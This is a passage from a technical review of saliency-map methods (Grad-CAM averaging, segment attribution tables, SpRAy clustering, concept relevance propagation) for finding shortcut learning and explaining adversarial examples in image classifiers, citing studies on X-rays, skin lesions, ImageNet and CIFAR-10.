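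*Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) applies this kind of average to brain scans. It fits Grad-CAM heatmaps to a standard brain, averages them separately for autistic people and controls, and compares the two averages. But a separate support vector machine makes the final diagnosis from the network's features. As the paper acknowledges, the heatmaps explain those features, not the diagnosis.

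*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch by making the maps part of the decision. The network produces a map of the evidence for each disease in a chest X-ray, and a linear classifier diagnoses each disease from a coarse version of its map. During training, the network also learns an average map for each disease, called a class centre.

To test these averages, Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. The text was legible in the average map for that condition, which required the tag to be in the same place each time. The top 10% of the map's pixels covered 74.7% of the tag. When the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for using anything outside the central region, the figure fell to 0.2%. This test provides stronger evidence than a map that matches medical expectations, because the researchers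 knew what the average should show.

### Ink marks on skin photographs

Skin photographs aren't aligned, but a researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can average the saliency on that feature wherever it appears. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, did this for the ink that doctors use to mark where they will take a biopsy. About two thirds of their 12,563 images of skin lesions had visible ink.

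A second network marked the set $R$ of inked pixels in each image. If $s_p$ is the saliency of pixel $p$, the mean saliency on the ink is

$$m=\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{p\in R}s_p$$

where $n_R$ is the number of inked pixels. Averaging $m$ over the validation images gives what Pfau and colleagues call global saliency. If an image has two inked pixels with saliencies of 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.2. A large ink mark with the same average saliency would also score 0.2.

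Averaging saliency scores over images makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. Some saliency methods are complete, meaning that the pixel scores add up to the network's confidence in its prediction. If the confidence is 0.9 and the inked pixels add up to 0.3, the map attributes a third of the confidence to ink. Pfau and colleagues used a complete method, competitive gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient and makes the classes compete for that pixel. They also used Grad-CAM, which is not complete and therefore needs rescaling. As an alternative to the mean, they measured what share of the most salient 2% of pixels fell on ink. Rescaling the map does not change this "peak" score.

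They trained three networks on datasets that differed in how often ink appeared in each class. In the baseline set, the share of images with ink ranged from 48% for ordinary moles to 76% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. The unbiased set had ink on 66% of the images in every class, and the ink-only set had ink on every image. The three networks performed about equally well, with average AUCs between 0.746 and 0.757, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown which one had learned to use ink.

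Mean saliency on ink varied more from class to class in the baseline network than in the other two, but the difference in variance between the baseline network (0.007) and the unbiased one (0.003) wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.33). Pfau and colleagues got clearer results from a more direct test, in which they blanked out everything except the ink. The baseline network kept the same prediction for 52% of the images, while the unbiased network switched to "Other" for 79% of them, which is sensible when the lesion is missing.

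The baseline network seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma and for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. This is surprising, since only 58% of the images in each of these two classes had ink, a smaller share than in any other class except moles. If the network had only learned which diagnoses go with ink, it should have favoured actinic keratosis. Pfau and colleagues suggest the network responded this way because ink looks like dark skin pigment, but they didn't test this.

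They also tested whether saliency on ink predicts mistakes. They started with the images that had the least saliency on ink, gradually added images with more, and recorded the accuracy at each step. Kendall's τ measures how consistently two quantities move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in the same direction). For lesions other than melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, τ was −0.889, so accuracy fell as images with more saliency on ink were added. For those two diagnoses, τ was 0.806, so accuracy rose, because the ink pushed the network towards an answer that happened to be correct.

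These correlations are strong, but each step includes all the images from the previous steps, so the points aren't independent and the reported P-values (below 0.0001) are too low. The correlations also come from networks trained on the baseline set plus 8,000 additional images.

The results depended on the saliency method and score. Over the whole validation set, the mean score failed to predict errors with competitive gradient × input, and the peak score apparently failed with Grad-CAM. The peak score with competitive gradient × input predicted errors best, but it failed the other test because it made the baseline network look no more biased than the other two. These failures may be partly due to pooling all the diagnoses, which could have cancelled out the opposite trends for different lesions.

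### Tables of named segments

Pfau and colleagues could measure reliance on ink because they already suspected it. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) object that this approach can't discover an unknown shortcut, and that a score for a single region is hard to interpret. A saliency of 15 on ink means little without the score for the lesion, or for ink in another network, to compare it with.

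Their alternative, the Segment Attribution Table, scores many regions at once. A segmentation network marks named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". If $M_i$ is the mask of segment $i$, with 1 for the pixels inside it and 0 elsewhere, and $A$ is the saliency map, the segment's mean saliency is

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y}(M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}$$

where $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the segment. This is the same mean that Pfau and colleagues used for ink. Some saliency methods give negative scores to evidence against a class, so Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of the mean. A segment whose pixels score 0.4 and −0.4 gets zero, while one with two pixels at −0.4 gets 0.4.

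Each row of the table gives a segment's name, mean saliency, size, position and rank within the image, where rank 1 is the highest mean saliency. Ranks make it easier to compare images whose saliency maps have different scales.

Combining the tables requires a rule for segments that are missing from some images. Relative aggregation averages over only the images where the segmenter found the segment. Absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero and ranks it below all the segments found in that image. Suppose the segmenter finds a watermark in two of ten images, with a mean saliency of 0.05, and eyes in eight of them, with a mean of 0.02. The watermark scores higher under relative aggregation (0.05 to 0.02), but the eyes score higher under absolute aggregation (0.016 to 0.010). Relative aggregation therefore makes a rare shortcut easier to spot, though the shortcut's score may be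 based on very few images.

Hinns and Martens tested their tables on a shortcut they had planted. They took photographs of horses and zebras from ImageNet and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. The watermarks had different words but the same colour and size. They trained a series of networks with more and more of the zebras watermarked, and made two versions of the test set, one clean and one with watermarks. They computed the saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Grad-CAM. This method passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time.

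The watermark stood out in the tables once at least 15% of the training zebra images had one. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share exceeded 25%. Beyond that point, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

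A pixel-by-pixel average would have divided the watermark's importance among four corners. Hinns and Martens argue that clustering the heatmaps would have a similar weakness, because it would probably put each corner in a different group. A named segment groups all the watermarks wherever they are. Sensitivity at 15% is also useful in practice, since researchers had earlier found a watermark shortcut in about 20% of the horse images in PASCAL VOC, another well-known collection.

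A high rank is harder to interpret when accuracy barely changes. Hinns and Martens interpret it as an early warning. The watermark may already have been raising the zebra score without changing many answers, but they didn't report the scores. The saliency method could also have exaggerated the watermark's importance.

The watermark test also depended on the researchers knowing what to look for. The segmenter, DINO-X, can mark any object a user names. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts that might characterise a class, edited the list, and for this test replaced "neck" with "watermark". Without that prompt, the table would probably have had no row for the shortcut. DINO-X can also choose its own segments, but it may not mark the relevant one.

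Prompts can be less specific when the shortcut is part of the scenery. Hinns and Martens also used a dataset whose training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls or fishing on water. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. For all three actions examined, the person mattered more in the second network and the scenery generally mattered less, but the person was the most important segment in only one of the six combinations of network and action.

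The segmenter can miss an object, label it wrongly, or mark a whole animal when the user wanted its parts, and these errors carry over into the table. Hinns and Martens found that six saliency methods largely agreed on which parts of a Chihuahua mattered, but warn that this agreement can be misleading because they used absolute aggregation, which ranks missing segments last. Parts that the segmenter found more often would therefore rank higher with any saliency method.

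### Regions that need no name

The newest methods rely less on naming a shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide every image into the same set of regions, which can be plain squares. They rank the regions of each image by mean saliency and take each region's median rank over the test set. They do this for three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the region ranks for the network under test are close to those for the sex-predicting network, and closer than the ranks for the balanced-data network are, the network under test may be using sex as a shortcut.

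This can work even when people can't see the relevant features, as with sex in a brain scan. But it requires labels for the attribute, two additional networks, and images that are at least roughly aligned. Achara and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational. Two networks could rely on the same brain region for different reasons.

Brain atlases provide predefined, named regions. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) averages saliency within each atlas region across patients with the same diagnosis and similar age. In Alzheimer's disease, the highest scores were in areas such as the hippocampus, where doctors already expected damage. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) averages by concept instead of by region, for example by measuring the average contribution of "striped" to the zebra score over 200 images. Two concepts can therefore have different scores even if they occupy the same pixels.

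### Region averages under attack

Engelmann and colleagues, Pfau and colleagues, and Hinns and Martens all used unattacked images. The closest experiments on adversarial examples measured only part of what a region average would show.

Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, used the object as the region. They took 38,245 ImageNet photographs that InceptionV3 classified correctly and attacked them with a one-step method, similar to FGSM, that pushes the prediction towards the least likely class. The attack succeeded on 74.1% of them. For each clean photograph, they compared the most important area of the Grad-CAM heatmap with a box drawn around the object. They divided the overlap by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1.

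This overlap averaged 0.647 for photographs on which the attack succeeded and 0.701 for those on which it failed. The attack succeeded on 82.8% of the 5,857 photographs with an overlap below 0.5. Networks therefore seem somewhat easier to fool when their heatmaps miss the object, but the difference is small. Wu and colleagues also found that heatmaps moved further when the attack succeeded. They didn't publish the overlap between attacked heatmaps and the object box, which would have shown whether the importance moved off the object.

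Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, came closer to using named regions. They attacked networks that estimate where a person is looking, restricting the attack to the eyes, nose, mouth or rest of the face. When they attacked only the nose or only the mouth, the heatmap moved to that part, but the network's estimate stayed far from the attackers' target. Attacking the eyes worked best. They drew these conclusions by looking at example heatmaps and did not average saliency over the regions.

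The face photographs that Chakraborty and colleagues used would suit a proper test. A segmenter could mark the eyes, nose, mouth, forehead and background in each clean photograph. Researchers should reuse these masks for the attacked copies, because the face hasn't moved and the attack might also fool the segmenter. They would then compute heatmaps of the clean and attacked photographs for the same target class, preferably the correct person, and record each region's share of the total saliency in both. Random noise of the same strength would provide a baseline.

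If the background's share rose from 10% to 30% on average and the eyes' share fell from 40% to 20%, the attack would have a consistent effect that MOD can't describe. If the background gained 20 points in half of the photographs and lost 20 in the other half, the average change would be zero despite large shifts. That would fit Chakraborty and colleagues' view that nobody can predict where the highlighted region will go. The test should therefore report the spread of the changes along with their average, and separate successful attacks from failed ones. Small regions would be a problem because Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse that an eye may occupy only a few cells.

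For retinal photographs or X-rays, researchers could subtract the average clean heatmap from the average attacked one, but they would first have to change Engelmann and colleagues' weights, which are the predicted probabilities of the correct disease. A successful attack lowers this probability, so the images with the most successful attacks would contribute almost nothing to the attacked average. Weighting both versions of each image by the clean version's probability would avoid this.

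## Sorting heatmaps into groups and concepts

Averaging heatmaps works best when a network uses similar evidence in every image. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that instead recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Its average heatmap for "ship" highlights the centre of the image because ships tend to be there.

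They propose sorting the heatmaps into groups and describing each group separately. Ideally, each group corresponds to one "prediction strategy", their term for a pattern of evidence that recurs across many images.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), developed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, starts with a heatmap for every image of one class. They compute the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Hinns and Martens used for their segment tables. The pixel scores in each heatmap add up to the class score. They then shrink each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores within each cell, which makes all the heatmaps the same size and speeds up the calculation. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

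The next step turns the heatmaps into a graph. Each heatmap is a node, and two heatmaps are linked if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images. The matrix $W$ has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal matrix $D$ contains each heatmap's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$.

The eigenvalues of $L$ show how many groups there are. Suppose there are four heatmaps, and the only links join 1 to 2 and 3 to 4:

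$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of unconnected groups, in this case two. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins heatmaps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but there is still a large jump after the second. The number of eigenvalues before this jump, called the eigengap, is the estimated number of groups.

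The eigenvectors show which heatmaps belong together. With the weak link, the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.095 is about (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), so its signs separate the first pair from the second. For real data, a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the heatmaps by their values in the first few eigenvectors. Someone then has to look at each group and work out what its heatmaps have in common.

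### Horses with a watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds hand-designed descriptions of small patches into a linear model. The two detected horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. (Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs with horses above those without.)

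About a fifth of the horse photographs have a small source tag near the bottom, because they come from the same online picture library. The Fisher vector classifier relied on this tag. It no longer detected the horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and it detected a horse in a photograph of a sports car when they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the convolutional network.

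SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse" into four groups:

- Heatmaps that highlight a horse and its rider.
- Heatmaps that highlight hurdles and other riding scenery.
- Heatmaps that highlight the tag in portrait photographs.
- Heatmaps that highlight the tag in landscape photographs.

The eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, so the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers also ran the same analysis on the convolutional network's heatmaps and on the photographs. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, not just how the photographs looked.

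This famous case is weaker evidence for clustering than it seems, because the researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand. A plain average of the classifier's horse heatmaps also highlighted the bottom of the image and its left corner, because the tag was always in roughly the same place. Clustering added a list of the affected photographs and separated the tag from the hurdles.

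Better evidence comes from the convolutional network's heatmaps for the aeroplane class. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was usually plain blue sky. SpRAy found a small group of heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this group when they checked the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

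They then tested whether the padding mattered. Mirrored padding, random colours, random noise and cropping all lowered the average score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. Plain sky-blue padding also tended to raise the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves.

### Ranking a thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into groups. (Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading his questioner's body language.)

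The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distances between groups with the spread inside them. Anders and colleagues cluster the heatmaps of a class in several ways, for example with different numbers of groups, and compute the separability $R(C)$ of each clustering $C$. The class score is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

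They first tested τ on handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained a separate network with 20% of that digit's training images coloured. They then coloured every validation image, so a network that relied on colour would mistake other digits for the one with coloured training images. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30% and τ was high, as it should be. The score failed for 8, where τ was close to zero even though the network often mistook coloured images for eights. For 1, τ was high although colour caused comparatively little confusion.

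On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest τ scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher τ strongly indicated a likely shortcut. In the other two sets, the ranking was hardly better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a shortcut. The researchers had to judge for themselves what counted as a shortcut.

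Their finds included a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, two different watermarks on pictures of cartons, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. But a group can also stand out for harmless reasons. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to τ contained good examples of swimming trunks, and the suspicious group, which showed men's bare upper bodies, came third. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a class more closely, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

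### Global Attribution Mapping

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) groups attributions by the order in which they rank the features. Its method, Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), first takes the absolute value of each feature's score and divides it by the total, so that the scores in each attribution add up to 1. Scores of 6, −3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This removes differences in scale, but also the distinction between evidence for a prediction and evidence against it.

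GAM then measures how differently two attributions rank the features. One option is a weighted version of Kendall's τ, which here measures distance instead of correlation (it has nothing to do with the separability score above). It looks at every pair of features and adds a penalty if the two attributions put them in a different order:

$$d(\pi,\sigma)=\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the order of } i \text{ and } j \text{ differs}],\qquad w_i=\pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)$$

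Here $\pi_w(i)$ and $\sigma_w(i)$ are the normalised scores of feature $i$ in the two attributions, so disagreements about important features count for more. Swapping the top two features of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), at a distance of 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324. Swapping the bottom two instead gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), at a distance of only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. Ibrahim and colleagues also offer a faster measure based on Spearman's rank correlation.

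The clustering algorithm, K-medoids, picks $K$ of the attributions as centres and assigns every other attribution to the nearest one. It then replaces each centre with the member of its group that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats the assignment and replacement until the groups stop changing. This gives a typical attribution for each group and the number of cases it represents. Because every centre is a real attribution, readers don't have to interpret a blend that matches no actual case.

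Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A was useful for the prediction in half of the cases, and only B in the other half. GAM divided 2,000 test cases into a group of 953 with a weight of 0.93 on A and a group of 1,047 with a weight of 0.95 on B. When A was the useful feature in 75% of cases, the groups contained 72% and 28% of the cases. The test was easy because with only two features, the distance depends entirely on which one ranks higher.

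The group sizes depended heavily on the attribution method. The results above used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a neutral baseline and the input, the evenly split data produced groups of 610 and 1,390. Ibrahim and colleagues found that these sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline.

The GAM paper includes no tests on images. Its other experiments used tabular data about mushrooms, irises and credit applications, and it explicitly excludes image recognition because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. GAM might work better on Segment Attribution Tables than on pixels, since the tables already rank named parts of each image.

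### From positions to channels

SpRAy has a related problem when it compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose three heatmaps on a 2 × 2 grid each have a value of 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere. That cell covers a watermark at the bottom left of the first image, the same watermark at the bottom right of the second, and a horse's head at the top left of the third. The distance between any two of these heatmaps is $\sqrt{2}$, so by this measure the two watermark heatmaps are no more similar to each other than either is to the horse heatmap.

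With enough images, a clustering algorithm would form one group per location. Hinns and Martens expected this weakness when they put watermarks in all four corners. The PASCAL VOC horses provide some evidence of it from real data, since SpRAy put the same tag into separate groups for portrait and landscape photographs. Two groups are easy to recognise as one shortcut, but an object that can appear anywhere might not form a group at all.

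One solution is to compare channels instead of positions. A channel that responds to lettering does so in any corner of the image. Suppose a network has one channel for lettering and one for horses' heads, and we add up the relevance of each channel over all positions. Both watermarked images give (1, 0), and the image with the horse's head gives (0, 1). The distance between the watermarked images is now zero, while each is still $\sqrt{2}$ from the third image.

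Anders and colleagues applied SpRAy to the relevance of hidden layers instead of pixels. The layer where groups were most distinct depended on the class. For "laptop" it was the input, where one group showed the same laptop from the same angle, and for "swimming trunks" it was an intermediate layer.

Concept relevance propagation shows the role of individual channels. It restricts layer-wise relevance propagation so that relevance passes only through chosen channels on its way back from the class score to the pixels, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. This produces a separate heatmap for each channel, such as one for the mouth and another for a watermark. Separate heatmaps also help when two features occupy the same pixels, as texture and colour often do, because an ordinary heatmap can't distinguish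 them.

The drawback is the number of heatmaps. A network of moderate size, ResNet-34, produces about 8,000 for a single photograph. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, reduce them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They flatten the heatmaps with the most relevance into the rows of a matrix $M$ and look for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $M$:

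$$M\approx UV$$

Each of the ten rows of $V$ is a new heatmap. The entries of $U$ are the weights used to approximate each original heatmap as a weighted sum of these ten. Because no entry of $U$ or $V$ can be negative, the ten heatmaps cannot cancel one another out, which tends to make them correspond to distinct parts of the picture.

The ten heatmaps still depend on where the bird is in the photograph, so Kondapaneni and colleagues can't compare them directly between images. They measure how closely each one resembles the original heatmap of every channel. This gives each heatmap a list of similarities, one per channel, that can be compared between images. A white wing patch should produce a similar list wherever the wing is. They then cluster the lists from all the images of a species, which gives at most seven groups.

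They evaluated the ten heatmaps on 300 photographs of five bird species, in which they had outlined the features that ornithologists use to tell the species apart. Their method matched these features almost as well as concept relevance propagation did, with a thirtieth as many heatmaps. Having fewer heatmaps makes the explanations easier to read, but the match is weak evidence that they are faithful, because the network may not use the same features as ornithologists.

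An earlier method, deep feature factorisation, applies the same mathematics to the network's activations. According to Kondapaneni and colleagues, it arranges the last convolutional layer's output for many images into a matrix, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. Positions with similar channel values end up in the same component, so heads from different photographs are grouped together, as are legs. However, activations show which features are present but not which ones affected the prediction.

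Prototype networks also match features at any position, but they do so within the classifier itself. They compare the channel values at each position with stored examples from training and keep the best match. All these methods work well only if channels, or combinations of them, correspond to recognisable features. If one filter responds to both lettering and fence posts, a group based on it will mix the two.

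### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds shortcuts under difficult conditions. They had planted or identified one shortcut in each image set, so they could check SpRAy's results. Most sets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the smallest groups, in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, had ten images each.

Most sets had two versions, which differed in how the shortcut was distributed. In the symmetric version, the shortcut pointed to the right class in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, it was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other. The researchers computed the heatmaps with concept relevance propagation and tried several layers, clustering algorithms and settings. SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions. For the worst and best of the four groups, the table shows the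 percentage of images in the group that belonged there.

| Image set | Shortcut | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Strength of a watermark | 20.0 | 99.4 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 64.5 | 99.8 |
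| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63.4 | 96.5 |

SpRAy worked well only on the squares, where the shortcut was simple and covered most of the image. For the smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to a group with ten true members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. It gave no usable labels for either version of a dataset where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex.

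Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender got these results by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions and drawing the boundaries by hand. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. This is a serious problem for a method meant to reveal unexpected shortcuts.

Some of SpRAy's failures are less clear-cut. In the tissue samples, it picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to belong to one class. In the blond-hair set, it grouped the faces by background colour instead of sex. The networks may have learned to use the bar and the background colour as shortcuts. If so, SpRAy found unexpected shortcuts, even though it failed to label the ones the researchers were looking for.

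Correcting a network with wrong labels can make it worse. One method in the study retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to the shortcut. On the follicles, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. But on the symmetric squares, the method worked better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the correct ones (79.6%), probably because there were too few validation images to choose reliably between versions of the network.

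The study suggests that SpRAy is likely to miss behaviour that is both rare and subtle. This is consistent with the original horse result, because the PASCAL VOC tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs. Every face in Delzer and Bender's set had a watermark, which varied only in strength, and the exceptions made up 2% of each class.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and adversarial examples

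Clustering suits shortcuts because the same feature recurs in many images. An adversarial perturbation usually doesn't recur, since an attack such as FGSM computes a new one for each image. Anders and colleagues contrast both with backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a trigger to some training images and changing their labels.

Researchers compared shortcuts and backdoors on CIFAR-10 by adding the same 3 × 3 patch in two ways. For the shortcut, they put it on 25% of the aeroplane images. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of the images and relabelled those images as aeroplanes. They then looked for outliers in the network's internal activations, without using heatmaps. This detected the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but was hardly better than guessing for the shortcut, with an AUC just above 0.5. A backdoor image labelled "aeroplane" usually shows something else,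 so the patch is the only evidence for its label. The shortcut images also contain an aeroplane, so the patch stands out much less.

For adversarial examples, the obvious approach is to cluster the changes between clean and attacked heatmaps. Lorenz and colleagues' plots for DeepFool already separated heatmaps that barely changed from those that changed a lot. Clustering could also show whether the heatmaps that changed a lot did so in similar ways.

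It could also test Chakraborty and colleagues' view that the shift is unpredictable. If they are right, the changes should form one loose cloud with no clear eigengap. But if attacks tend to move importance from the face to the background, or from the eyes to the forehead, each kind of change should form its own group.

The choice between clustering by position and clustering by channel would matter here too. Attacks might highlight a different part of each photograph but increase the relevance of the same few channels every time, in which case only clustering by channel would reveal the pattern.

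## Explaining attacks by features and not by location

If attacks work by activating particular channels, location may matter very little. An attack would mainly change what the network detects in a region and have much less effect on which region it relies on. Even a careful summary of locations would then fail to explain why the network gets attacked images wrong.

Suppose a network has one channel for fur and another for a pattern too faint for people to see. In a photograph with a dog at the top left, the fur channel has a value of 2 in the top-left cell and the faint-pattern channel has a value of 0. If fur has a weight of 0.5 for "dog", the Grad-CAM heatmap for "dog" has a 1 at the top left. An attack then swaps the two values. If the faint pattern has a weight of 0.5 for "airliner", the network now predicts "airliner", and the heatmap for that class also has a 1 at the top left. The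 two heatmaps are identical, with a NISSIM of 0, although both the evidence and the answer have changed. (The heatmap for "dog" would have changed, so the result depends on the target class.)

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) supplied the main argument for this view, although it is not about heatmaps. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network will use any pattern that predicts the label. People recognise a dog by its ears and tail. Photographs of dogs may also contain faint patterns that predict the label just as well, and ordinary training gives the network no reason to prefer the ears. If a tiny change to the pixels can reverse one of these faint patterns, an attacker can make that change to alter the prediction.

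Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it remains useful under the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attack allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0$$

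Suppose furriness has an average agreement of 0.6 and a faint texture has one of 0.4, so both help the network on clean images. An attack can lower the agreement of furriness by at most 0.1, which leaves it useful at 0.5. But an attack can lower the agreement of the texture by 0.7, to −0.3, so that it points to the wrong class. The texture is a non-robust feature, and it is the only one of the two that helps the attacker.

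The argument could also explain why transferred attacks work. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses these patterns can fool all of them.

### Training on relabelled attacks

To test whether attacks change patterns that are useful on ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might get the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on clean photographs with the correct labels.

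In one version of the experiment, they chose each new label at random, so the visible content gave almost no information about it. In the other, they used a fixed rule, for example relabelling every dog as a "cat". A network that learned what the dogs looked like would then classify clean dogs as "cats", which would lower its test accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table shows accuracy on clean test images in percent.

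| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, reduced ImageNet | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Attacked, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Attacked, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks had seen almost no correctly labelled objects, so they must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The perturbations are hardly visible to people, but they evidently contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the new class.

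Gabriel Goh replied that an attack might add a little robust evidence for the new label. He found that this leakage could explain a small amount of accuracy in the random version. It is a less plausible explanation for the accuracy under the fixed rule, where the robust evidence points to the wrong class.

Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. Networks trained on these examples did not learn to classify clean images. When Crawford and colleagues reran this test, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing. Some attacks therefore exploit a quirk of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this because they argue only that fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples.

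Crawford and colleagues then measured how common each kind of attack is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. Their score is the change in this average between the clean and the attacked image, divided by the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the image belonged to the new class. A score near 0 means the attack affects only the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

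Bugs were common in weak attacks on an ordinary ResNet50. At ε = 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, but at ε = 8/255 (about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale) only 0.2% did. Three of the four attack strengths in Chakraborty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment were above 0.03. They used different images and a different attack, so this is only weak evidence that most of their attacks changed features that several networks share.

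Robust features are also harder to isolate than their definitions suggest. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set meant to contain only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced fairly robust networks. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on the new set kept 42.2% accuracy at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At ε = 8/255, the network trained on the new set kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the new set still used fragile features, and they concluded that the training images alone don't determine which features a network learns.

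### Features that share neurons

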